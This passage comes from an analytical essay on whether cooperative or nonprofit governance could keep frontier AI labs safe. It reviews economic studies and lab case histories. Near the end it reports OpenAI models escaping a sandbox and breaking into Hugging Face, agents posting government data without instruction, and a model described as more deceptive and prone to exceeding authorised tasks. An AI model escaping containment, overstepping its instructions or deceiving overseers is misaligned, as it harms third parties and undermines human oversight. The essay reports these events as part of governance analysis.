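An asset lock works differently. It removes members' financial reason to vote for the sale, so even a mild attachment to the mission can be enough for a member to vote against it. But the lock cannot stop researchers from leaving. A company that would have paid $2 billion for the laboratory could instead offer each member $10 million to change jobs and save half the money. It would not get the models or the code, but some buyers would be satisfied with the people, as Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023 suggested.

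The lock also makes capital harder to raise. An investor who put in $50 million for a tenth of an ordinary company would receive $200 million from the sale. In a locked cooperative, she could expect her money back with modest interest at best. If she thinks nine out of ten such laboratories will fail, the one that succeeds must return ten times her investment for her to break even, which is far more than modest interest would pay. Investors take that risk because a huge sale is possible, but the same possibility might lead members to abandon the mission.

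The remaining sources of money are limited. Putterman thinks finance may be the most promising explanation for the rarity of worker-controlled firms, because workers usually have less wealth than investors and are less willing to bear risk. Most researchers would be imprudent to depend on one laboratory for both their salary and savings. Banks generally avoid start-ups with uncertain prospects, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. A laboratory with an asset lock would therefore depend mainly on donors, governments and customers, and probably could not pay for frontier training.

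### Amoral drift without shareholders

The Harvard chapter takes its title from Hart and Zingales's theory about why companies with good intentions lose them. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they reject the idea that a company should just make money and let its owners give it to good causes. That works if the owners' donations can undo the harm the company does, but often they can't. In their example, a shop that refuses to sell the high-capacity magazines used in mass shootings may do more good than one that sells them and donates the profits to gun control. Releasing the weights of a dangerous AI model is a similar case, because nobody can recall the copies.

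In their model, a company chooses between a "clean" action and a more profitable "dirty" one. Suppose a laboratory could release a model now for a profit of $100 million, causing $60 million of harm to other people, or fix it first and make $80 million without any harm. Each voter gives the harm a weight λ between 0, which means ignoring it, and 1, which means counting it in full. She votes to fix the model if

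80 > 100 − 60λ

or, in other words, if λ is greater than one-third.

Hart and Zingales assume that people apply this weight only to decisions they feel responsible for. A shareholder voting on the release imagines that her vote could decide it, and may choose the clean action. But if a bidder who plans to release the model at once offers $90 million for the company, she may sell, because with a millionth of the shares she feels that her choice won't affect whether the bid succeeds. Directors who foresee this may release the model themselves to avoid a takeover. Because of this process, called amoral drift, Hart and Zingales (2016) suggest in *Should a Company Pursue Shareholder Value?* that public companies may tend to become less ethical over time.

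A cooperative whose memberships cannot be sold is protected from this kind of takeover. Its members would have to vote openly for a sale, and in a group of 100 each would find it hard to see their vote as irrelevant. On this theory, a cooperative should resist the drift better than a listed company whose shareholders have the same values.

However, the members would also have more to lose. Fixing the model costs $20 million, which is $20 for a shareholder with a millionth of the company and $200,000 for each of 100 members who share the profits. Hart and Zingales assume that voters scale down the harm in proportion to their holding, so the size of the stake makes no difference in their model. That seems doubtful, because many people who would give up $20 for strangers would not give up half a year's income.

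The Harvard chapter argues that drift can happen without pressure from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders to answer to when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but it gave way after employees threatened to leave. The chapter calls these employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders" because they had a large stake in future profits and supplied skills or computing power that OpenAI could not do without. A worker cooperative that distributed its profits would make all its members superstakeholders and give them voting control as well.

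Paying fixed salaries would reduce this pressure. According to the chapter, salaried staff are likely to prefer steadier choices, because they could lose their jobs if a risky choice failed and would gain little if it succeeded. But a laboratory without shares to offer would have to compete for researchers against companies that can make them rich.

The chapter discusses two financial remedies. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety targets, but somebody would have to measure safety, and harm might appear long after a typical three-year performance period. It could also issue bonds that it need not repay if it achieves its social goals. Such bonds would suit a cooperative better, since bondholders need no votes and the members would lose money by abandoning the mission. However, it would be hard to find enough investors willing to lose their money if the cooperative achieved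 its goals.

### Members and everyone else

Most of these theories leave out people who have no dealings with the organisation. Hansmann's total includes costs to staff, investors and customers, but not losses to a stranger harmed by an AI system. Kelsey and Milne call a takeover efficient if the members and the buyer gain more than they lose. Ward assumes that members care only about income per head. In all these models, self-government protects members from managers and investors but does not make them act for outsiders.

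Member ownership would change who receives the profit, but it would not end the race that O'Neill and colleagues criticise. A cooperative that sold models in the same market as the frontier labs could lose customers by testing for longer, and its members would bear the loss.

Hart and Zingales include harm to outsiders, but it affects a vote only as much as the voters care about it. If all 100 members gave that harm a weight of one-quarter, they would unanimously release the faulty model. A cooperative could try to admit people who care more about outsiders, though applicants would have an incentive to exaggerate how much they care. It could also give votes to representatives of the public, but this would bring the disagreements that Hansmann thinks most firms avoid by having similar owners.

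## How member-owned organisations perform: comparisons and experiments from other fields

Economists have tested many of these predictions, though mostly on cooperatives in ordinary trades such as printing, transport and construction. Their main difficulty is selection bias, because people who start or join cooperatives differ from people who don't. If unusually committed workers start cooperatives, their commitment may explain the firms' success better than member voting does. Cooperatives can also look less effective than they are if workers join only when nobody else will hire them. Nobody assigns ownership of firms at random, so researchers adjust for the differences they can measure, follow the same person or firm through a change, or look for a chance event that affected some organisations more than others.

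### Survival, productivity and investment

Worker-managed firms in Uruguay closed less often than other firms, so quick failure may not be why worker cooperatives are rare. *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (Burdín, 2013) used social security records to follow 29,125 firms that opened between 1997 and 2009. Workers controlled 223 of them. About 40% of these closed during the period, compared with 53% of the others.

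The raw figures overstate the cooperatives' survival advantage, because Uruguayan law requires cooperatives to have at least six members and very small firms close more often. Burdín therefore left out firms that started with fewer than six workers, and adjusted for size, starting wages, industry, year of opening and taxes. A worker-managed firm's risk of closing at any given time was still 29% lower than a conventional firm's. Burdín got much the same result from models that allow for unmeasured differences between firms, but these models cannot rule out that founders who chose a cooperative were more determined from the start.

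The advantage came from services, where the risk of closing was 46% lower. Burdín found no significant difference in manufacturing or transport. Service firms need less equipment, so the result fits Hansmann's view that worker ownership suits firms that need little capital, such as a laboratory that spends most of its money on salaries.

In *Productivity, Capital and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms*, Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago (2011) found that French worker cooperatives were about as productive as other firms in most industries. They compared about 7,000 firms a year, some 500 of them cooperatives, in the late 1980s and the 1990s. For each industry, they estimated how much value a firm added with a given amount of labour and capital. By the most robust estimates, cooperatives were 18% more productive than other firms in paper and wood and 7% more productive in printing and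 publishing.

Fakhfakh and colleagues also calculated how much each kind of firm would have produced with the same staff and equipment if it had organised its work like the other kind. In several industries, conventional firms would have produced more by working as cooperatives do, while cooperatives would hardly ever have gained from working as conventional firms do.

The French data are evidence against the horizon problem, members' supposed reluctance to pay for long-term investments. In every industry, the cooperatives' capital grew at least as fast as that of conventional firms. This may be partly because French law requires cooperatives to put some of their profit into indivisible reserves, which averaged about €28,300 per employee by 2006. That amount is useful to a printing firm, but it would buy an AI lab only about one high-end chip per employee.

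France is a good place to make this comparison because its law makes it very hard to turn a cooperative into an ordinary company. In other countries, the most successful cooperatives may sell themselves and the least successful may change their form, which biases the sample of those that remain. But Fakhfakh and colleagues had to leave out pharmaceuticals, aeronautics and energy because those industries had no cooperatives. Like frontier AI, they depend heavily on research or expensive equipment. The good results from printers and builders therefore don't show whether a cooperative could get started in such an industry.

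A recent Italian study comes closer to observing the same firm under two kinds of owner. In *Buying Out the Means of Production*, Benveniste (2025) studied worker buyouts, in which employees buy their firm and turn it into a cooperative. Because these firms are usually in financial trouble, Benveniste made the comparison fairer by matching 26 buyouts with 92 firms that also went through a restructuring but kept conventional owners. Three years earlier, the matched firms had been in the same sector and in similar bands for size, hiring and profit. Benveniste then compared how much each group changed.

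The buyouts had no significant effect on investment or value added per worker, although revenue per worker fell by 28%. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 26 buyouts, and about half of the eligible buyouts had no suitable match. Still, the result agrees with the French one, and the method deals with selection better than the French study's did. The evidence gives little reason to expect a laboratory to become less efficient just because its staff elected the board.

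### Pay and job security

When sales change, cooperatives seem to adjust pay more and jobs less than conventional firms do, as theory predicts. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006), in *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*, linked the records of almost 13,000 Italian workers a year with those of their employers, from 1982 to 1994. When a firm's sales were 10% above their usual trend, pay rose by about 1% in cooperatives and by 0.3–0.5% in conventional firms. Employment rose by about 2.5% in cooperatives and by almost 4% in conventional firms.

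Pay in the Italian cooperatives was also 14% lower. To reduce selection bias, Pencavel and colleagues followed workers who moved between the two kinds of firm and compared each worker's pay in one with the same worker's pay in the other. This removes the effect of fixed traits, such as schooling or a lasting dislike of risk, but not the effect of whatever made the worker move. For example, someone who joins a cooperative after losing a better-paid job will earn less there, but the cooperative may not be the cause.

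Benveniste found that weekly wages fell by 9.3% after a buyout. Including an estimate of members' profit shares reduced the fall to 5.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Uruguay, workers who moved into worker-managed firms earned slightly more. Cooperatives therefore don't always pay less, and national tax rules and wage agreements probably explain some of the variation.

Steady employment would help a laboratory keep a research team together, but large computing bills would make it harder to provide. Suppose a laboratory has an income of $40 million, spends $20 million on salaries and is committed to paying the other $20 million to a cloud company. If its income falls by 10%, it has $16 million left for salaries. To keep everyone, it would have to cut pay by 20% or draw on reserves. A printing cooperative can buy less paper when orders fall, so it would have less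 need to do either.

### Whether the ablest members leave

A cooperative that cuts pay is most likely to lose people when other employers want to hire them. Members who earn less than average can vote to make pay more equal, and those whose pay falls can leave. Burdín (2016), in *Equality Under Threat by the Talented*, tested both claims in Uruguay. People a fifth of the way up the pay scale earned 18% more in worker-managed firms than similar workers in conventional firms, while people four-fifths of the way up earned 4% less.

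Members who earned more than their firm's median were 3.7 times as likely to quit at any given time as those who earned less, and members in the top fifth were 4.5 times as likely. Burdín had no direct measure of ability, so he used each member's place on the firm's pay scale instead.

Equal pay appears to cause high earners to leave cooperatives. Using tax records from 2009 to 2012, Burdín found that high earners in conventional firms were less likely to leave than their colleagues, so high earners do not change jobs more often everywhere. Among the cooperatives, their tendency to leave was about twice as strong where pay was unusually equal, and it increased when outside jobs became more attractive.

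In the Italian buyouts, earnings including estimated profit shares also fell more near the top of the firm's pay scale (10.7%) than in the middle (2.2%). Employment fell by about 35% after the buyout, mainly because people quit, but recovered within three years. The people who left had earned more beforehand than those who left the comparison firms. Workers had another reason to leave besides pay, since those who stayed often had to put their unemployment benefits into a struggling business.

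Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements that traditionally divided their income equally, were a more extreme case. Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, reports that more than 20% of members left between 1983 and 1995, and that the more educated and skilled were more likely to leave. Abramitzky (2004), in *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection*, linked people's records across two censuses and found that those who joined a kibbutz tended to have weaker earning prospects than those who did not, a pattern known as adverse selection. According to Stanford Magazine, kibbutzim put applicants through long trial periods to guard against this.

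Shared property kept many able members from leaving. A member did not own even her house, so she lost her share of everything if she left. Abramitzky used a financial crisis to measure how much this mattered. In 1985 an anti-inflation programme left many kibbutzim with heavy debts, and the size of each debt depended largely on when the kibbutz had borrowed. Later regulation stopped richer kibbutzim from supporting poorer ones. Abramitzky could then compare 184 kibbutzim whose wealth differed partly by luck, although good financial management must have played some part.

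Wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and stayed more equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in wealth raised the chance that a kibbutz still shared its income equally from about 14% to 26%. Kibbutzim with a stronger socialist ideology also stayed more equal, but wealth explained more of the variation, and ideology did not affect how many people left. The findings on departures may not apply to other periods, according to a review of Abramitzky's later book, *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*.

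This evidence is the most worrying for a research cooperative. High earners in Uruguay left member-owned firms where the typical pay sacrifice was around 4%. The gap could be far larger in AI. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher paid $300,000 a year by a cooperative would take more than 300 years to earn that much. The cooperative would also lack the hold that a kibbutz has on its members, because a researcher who resigns loses the use of its code and computers but can get better ones at a frontier lab.

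Belief in the mission might make up for some of the difference. Founding members of Uruguayan worker-managed firms were less likely to quit than later recruits, and high-earning founders were less likely to quit than other high earners. Burdín suggests that founders were more committed, but adds that they may have had more invested in the firm. The kibbutz results are less hopeful, since members of the most ideological settlements left about as often as other members.

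A cooperative can reduce the problem by giving members equal votes but unequal pay. The Uruguayan results suggest that larger differences in pay would keep more of the most able people. However, the members would have to vote for those differences, and most of them would not receive the higher pay.

### Voting to end member ownership

Members may give up ownership of an organisation if they can share out its accumulated wealth, as happened at many British building societies. A building society takes savings and lends for mortgages, and its customers are its members. An Act of 1986 let societies convert into companies with shareholders, and ten of them, including most of the largest, gave up member ownership between 1989 and 2000. Members typically received free shares or cash, often worth more than £1,000. Earlier generations of savers had built up most of this wealth.

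The prospect of a windfall attracted people whom the newspapers called carpetbaggers, who opened accounts at one society after another in the hope that it would convert. The pressure to convert did not always come from the directors. Bradford & Bingley's board wanted the society to remain mutual, but in 1999 an ordinary member proposed conversion and the members voted for it.

In November 1997 Nationwide, the largest remaining building society, began requiring new members to agree that any windfall they received would go to charity if the society converted within five years. This removed the reason to join just to vote for conversion, though conversion was still allowed. The rule did not bind existing members, who rejected conversion only narrowly in 1998. Other societies adopted similar rules, and no large society has converted since 2000. The rules probably helped, but many of the most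 tempting targets had already converted by then.

None of the ten building societies that converted survived as an independent bank. Other banks bought most of them, and in 2008 the government nationalised Northern Rock and took over Bradford & Bingley's mortgages. Northern Rock had grown by borrowing heavily on financial markets, which the law restricts for building societies. This history doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because the societies that converted were mostly large and ambitious, and some that stayed mutual also needed rescuing during the financial crisis.

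The most useful lesson for a laboratory is that an asset lock is easier to adopt early. Nationwide could easily impose its rule on people who had not yet joined, but not on those who already expected a windfall. Members of a laboratory with no valuable model give up almost nothing by adopting an asset lock, but they are unlikely to vote for one after a technology company has offered each of them $20 million.

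### What happened when rivals pooled their research

SEMATECH, the consortium that 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987, is a test of cooperation between companies instead of individuals. The US government paid about $100 million a year towards it until 1996. In *High-tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) examined whether SEMATECH made its members spend more or less on research.

There were good arguments that joint research would raise companies' total research spending, and good arguments that it would lower it. A company may neglect research that its rivals can easily copy, so a joint commitment to pay for it could raise total spending. But if several companies have been doing the same experiments separately, they can share one set of results and spend less. For example, three AI companies that each spent $10 million on a similar test for deception might build one together for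 $12 million, which would cut their combined spending by $18 million with no loss of research.

Irwin and Klenow compared the change in members' research spending after they joined the consortium with the change at American chipmakers outside it. They estimated that membership reduced firms' research spending by about 9%, or $300 million a year in total. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between firms and for industry-wide changes, but it does not fully remove selection bias, because the members were mostly large companies whose spending might have changed anyway.

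Irwin and Klenow thought the members were probably avoiding duplicating research. If so, SEMATECH made research cheaper, but the companies might have paid for it without public money. The same could happen with a joint safety programme. If frontier labs saved $18 million by sharing a test, they could spend it on more safety research or on training a larger model. A government that wanted more safety research would need to require the labs to promise a minimum level of spending on it in return for its subsidy.

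SEMATECH's members were also reluctant to share their most valuable manufacturing methods, and the consortium turned increasingly to helping their shared equipment suppliers. AI companies would probably also find it easier to share testing tools than to explain how they train their models. Shared tools would still be useful, but safety researchers may also need the information about training.

### Whether people behave differently when they have a vote

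Experiments can deal with selection bias more directly, because researchers can randomly choose who gets a say. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, asked whether people are more likely to follow a rule when they have chosen it. Students in groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma for money, then voted on whether to fine anyone who acted selfishly while the other player cooperated.

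Groups that vote for a fine probably contain more cooperative people, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of voting. To avoid this, the researchers had a computer decide at random whether to count a group's votes. If it ignored them, it decided at random whether to impose the fine. They could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, differing only in whether the group or the computer had chosen it. The fine increased cooperation about 40% more when the group had chosen it.

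This is good evidence that voting can have an effect of its own, although part of the effect may come from students learning that most of their group wants to cooperate. A laboratory might get better compliance with a tedious security rule if its researchers had voted for it. But the students were voting on a rule that would benefit them, so the experiment is not evidence that members would vote for a rule that mainly benefits outsiders.

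Wu and Paluck tested a milder kind of participation in a Chinese textile factory with 65 work groups and 1,752 workers. They randomly assigned about half the groups to hold a 20-minute meeting each week for six weeks, in which the supervisor stepped aside and the workers discussed problems, ideas and goals. The other groups kept their usual meetings, with an observer present so that being watched could not explain the result. *Having a Voice in Your Group* (2022) reports that the participatory meetings raised individual output by an average of 10.6%, and that the gain lasted at least nine weeks after the experiment.

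The meetings also affected how workers thought about authority. In *Participatory Practices at Work Change Attitudes and Behavior Toward Societal Authority and Justice* (2020), Wu and Paluck combined the factory results with a similar experiment on staff at an American university. A month after the meetings ended, participants were less authoritarian and more willing to take part in political and family decisions. At an AI lab, staff with these attitudes might be more willing to challenge a manager who wanted to release a model too early.

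Garment output is much easier to measure than research, so the 10.6% figure does not show how much a laboratory would gain. The workers could speak at the meetings but gained no control rights, such as the power to dismiss a director or stop a sale. A frontier lab could hold the same meetings without changing its ownership, so the experiment is stronger evidence for listening to staff than for cooperatives.

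### Asking the public to write a model's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, tried giving outsiders a say in an AI model's behaviour. Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles written by its employees that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. For the trial, called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles online and voted on one another's suggestions, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

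The researchers removed irrelevant statements, merged similar ones and rewrote those with the most support as training instructions. They left out principles that divided the participants, such as one on whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty. About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people.

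The researchers then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, including disability. The method was better at finding existing agreement than at settling disagreements, which a laboratory's hardest decisions are likely to involve.

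The trial had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company added a principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants had no power to make it adopt any principle. Anthropic's own staff wrote the new and much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts but no public vote.

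## What happened when the laboratories' missions met pressure: case histories

Frontier labs have several times had to decide whether to hold back a dangerous product that investors wanted, a decision few of the cooperatives in those studies ever faced. The labs' histories are harder to interpret than a study of 29,000 firms, because each episode happened only once and most people who know the details have a stake in how the events are seen.

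### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders had negotiated for an ethics board to oversee the technology, but Google never named its members. Over the following years, the founders sought further limits on Google's control because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. They proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to Singh's (2021) summary of a Wall Street Journal report, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

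Google called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The founders had little to bargain with, since Google owned the company outright. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet had forgiven it a debt of £1.1 billion. The founders could have resigned, but they would have left the computers and the research behind.

They would have been in a much stronger position before the sale, when they could still refuse to sign. The case doesn't show that an independent DeepMind would have been more careful. The company would have needed a lot of outside money, and whoever provided it might also have wanted control.

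DeepMind has since moved closer to its parent. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*). Several engineers told Nolan they feared the firewall between the two companies was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. But Google can change that autonomy whenever it likes, because it is a management practice rather than the legal right the founders had wanted.

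### OpenAI takes on investors

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which looked like a better safeguard because it had no shareholders to satisfy. But it depended on donations. Although its backers announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million, far too little to train the models it planned.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under its nonprofit that could take investors' money and give staff equity (a share in future profits). The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes several protections. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", and the partnership agreement for one subsidiary put the nonprofit's purposes ahead of profit. Investors would get nothing from licences to AGI, and they agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment.

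Suppose an early investor put in $10 million under the highest cap. If her stake earned $400 million, she would keep all of it, and the nonprofit would receive a share only once she had made $1 billion. The cap was meant for the extreme case in which AGI made its owners enormously rich. In every other case, she would have the same incentives as any other start-up investor.

The people in charge of OpenAI's original safeguard decided that they could not afford it and lawfully replaced it. They may well have been right about the money, since Microsoft invested $1 billion within months and another $10 billion in 2023, a large part of it probably in cloud computing credits. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. The new structure had therefore solved the funding problem by giving staff a large financial stake that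 they could lose and making the laboratory dependent on a single supplier that could shut it down.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On paper, the nonprofit's board had all the power it needed. It answered to no shareholders, chose its own members and could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 it had six directors: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company. Sutskever and the three outsiders decided to remove Altman. Fan and Nguyen describe what happened next.

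| Date in November 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 17th | The board dismisses Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with it. It also removes Brockman as chairman, and he resigns from the company. |
| Saturday 18th | Sources report that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wants both men back. |
| Sunday 19th | Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, becomes interim chief executive. |
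| Monday 20th | Microsoft announces that Altman and Brockman will run a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threaten to join them. |
| Tuesday 21st and Wednesday 22nd | OpenAI agrees to take Altman back and names a new board. |

About 95% of the staff had signed the letter. They wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated, the whole board replaced, and two independent directors they named appointed. Sutskever signed it three days after helping to dismiss Altman. The signatories got most of this, but Adam D'Angelo, one of the old directors, kept his seat, and neither Altman nor Brockman was on the new board at first. Altman rejoined it in March 2024.

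Microsoft made the staff's threat to resign believable. The staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees, so they could resign without being left unemployed. Microsoft also had reason to want a quick settlement, because its share price had fallen on the news of the dismissal.

The staff also had a lot of money at stake. Investors were arranging to buy employees' shares, but some were pulling out and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale closed in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee whose shares had been worth $500,000 at the earlier price now had about $1.4 million, but might have had nothing if the company had collapsed in November.

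There is only weak evidence for the common description of the episode as a fight between safety and profit. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. However, OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the directors who received the findings had replaced the ones whose conduct was in question. One of the departing directors said the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. The case does show that the board, despite its full legal authority, could not make its decision last a week.

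#### Votes for staff who hold equity

This complicates the case for giving researchers control. If OpenAI had been a worker cooperative, the 670 of its 700 members who threatened to resign could have lawfully dismissed the board instead. Even a rule requiring a nine-tenths majority, or 630 votes, would not have protected the board.

Some of the staff probably signed for financial reasons, but we can't tell from the letter how many. The signatories accused the board of incompetence and of undermining the mission, and the directors had given them very little explanation. Many employees were also loyal to Altman. Colleagues could see who had signed, so holding out on Monday afternoon must have been uncomfortable.

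Elections might have prevented the crisis. A board that depended on the members' votes would have had a strong reason to show them its evidence before dismissing a popular chief executive, or at least on the same day. OpenAI's directors told almost nobody in advance and seem to have assumed that the legal power to act was enough.

Still, the letter is a reason not to give researchers both large equity stakes and control of the board, because there may be no disinterested group left to outvote them. A laboratory could instead pay fixed salaries, or give staff equity but no vote on questions of safety. But neither would have stopped Microsoft from offering the staff jobs. Any laboratory whose staff can all find better-paid work elsewhere has to persuade them, whatever its rules say about who is in charge.

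### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its business into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a "significant" stake. The company would run the business, and the nonprofit would concentrate on charitable work in fields such as health and education. OpenAI argued that neither donations nor investment with capped profits could pay for AGI. Investors were also pressing for the change, and the Japanese firm SoftBank could cut a planned investment of up to $40 billion to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

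The main objection to OpenAI's plan was that the nonprofit would be selling its control of AGI, which no amount of money for hospitals and schools could replace. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees and law professors asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware in a letter to stop the plan. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started a competitor, xAI, was already suing it for allegedly betraying its charitable mission. In February 2025 he had also led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected the bid, but it made it harder for OpenAI to argue that those assets were worth much less.

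In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI changed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The final terms of October 2025 gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, its present powers over directors and releases. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on profits.

Musk's lawsuit had much less effect. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring ahead of a trial, and OpenAI completed it before the case reached a jury. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its early donors.

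The attorneys general succeeded where OpenAI's board had failed in 2023. They had no shares in the company, OpenAI could not replace them, and its staff could not pressure them by resigning. OpenAI also needed their agreement, because investors were unlikely to commit tens of billions of dollars to a restructuring that a state might challenge in court. But the attorneys general had this power only because OpenAI had started as a charity. The nearest equivalent for a cooperative is the French government's say over the conversion of a SCIC. A laboratory that can change its form by a vote of its members alone does not need any outsider's approval.

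### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities. This was one of the clearest commitments any AI company had made. The policy defined levels of danger and the precautions Anthropic had to have in place at each level before going further.

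Anthropic has revised the policy several times. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security level, it narrowed that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal the model. The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

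Anthropic gave the usual reason, that a careful developer who stops leaves the frontier to less careful ones. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors pressed ahead.

Critics thought the company was abandoning a promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without a fixed threshold at which everyone could raise the alarm, the danger might grow a little with each model and never set one off.

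Anthropic's argument describes the race reasonably well, but it applied equally well in 2023, when the company made the promise. It already had competitors then, and nobody expected them to stop. The models had since come much closer to the point at which the promise would restrict the company. Anthropic may also have learned that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is a better reason for rewriting the rule than the existence of rivals. The requirement that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve some decisions to proceed replaces part of what Anthropic gave up.

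Anthropic's leadership did not need outside permission to make the change. A cooperative's members could drop a similar promise just as easily if their rules allowed it by an ordinary vote.

### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI paused five months after Anthropic dropped its promise. In July 2026 it disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of skill at cyberattacks.

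OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even one the company never plans to release. The framework did not prevent the break-in. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the uses it thought most dangerous and had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company described "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring alone uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, so every $100 million of that work now costs about $20 million more.

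A second pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one incident, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, differs slightly. It says the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and came after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

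OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after announcing the delay.

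These decisions are the best evidence that a frontier lab can put safety ahead of a release despite commercial pressure. OpenAI stopped without a court or regulator ordering it to, even though it had investors, was preparing for a stock market listing and had a close rival in Anthropic.

OpenAI may have had reasons other than commitment to its mission. It acted after public embarrassments, while lawmakers were demanding a slowdown, and another break-in might have harmed it more than a few weeks' delay. President Trump, however, opposed a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September to preserve capacity. Pausing a training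 run can free chips for customers, although nothing suggests that this was the motive.

OpenAI's researchers probably also influenced the pause. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that the company was making a legitimate effort not to release misaligned models, and he connected the pause with discontent among its researchers. If he is right, the staff whose letter had defeated the board in 2023 were now pushing for caution, with no more formal power than before. OpenAI did not mention the OpenAI Foundation or its safety committee in the August announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether either influenced the decision.

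OpenAI has since made its rules stricter. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. By November the company had cut frontier training off from the live internet and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The remaining weakness is that OpenAI's managers decided when to stop and when the new safeguards were good enough to start again.

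### Leaving or staying

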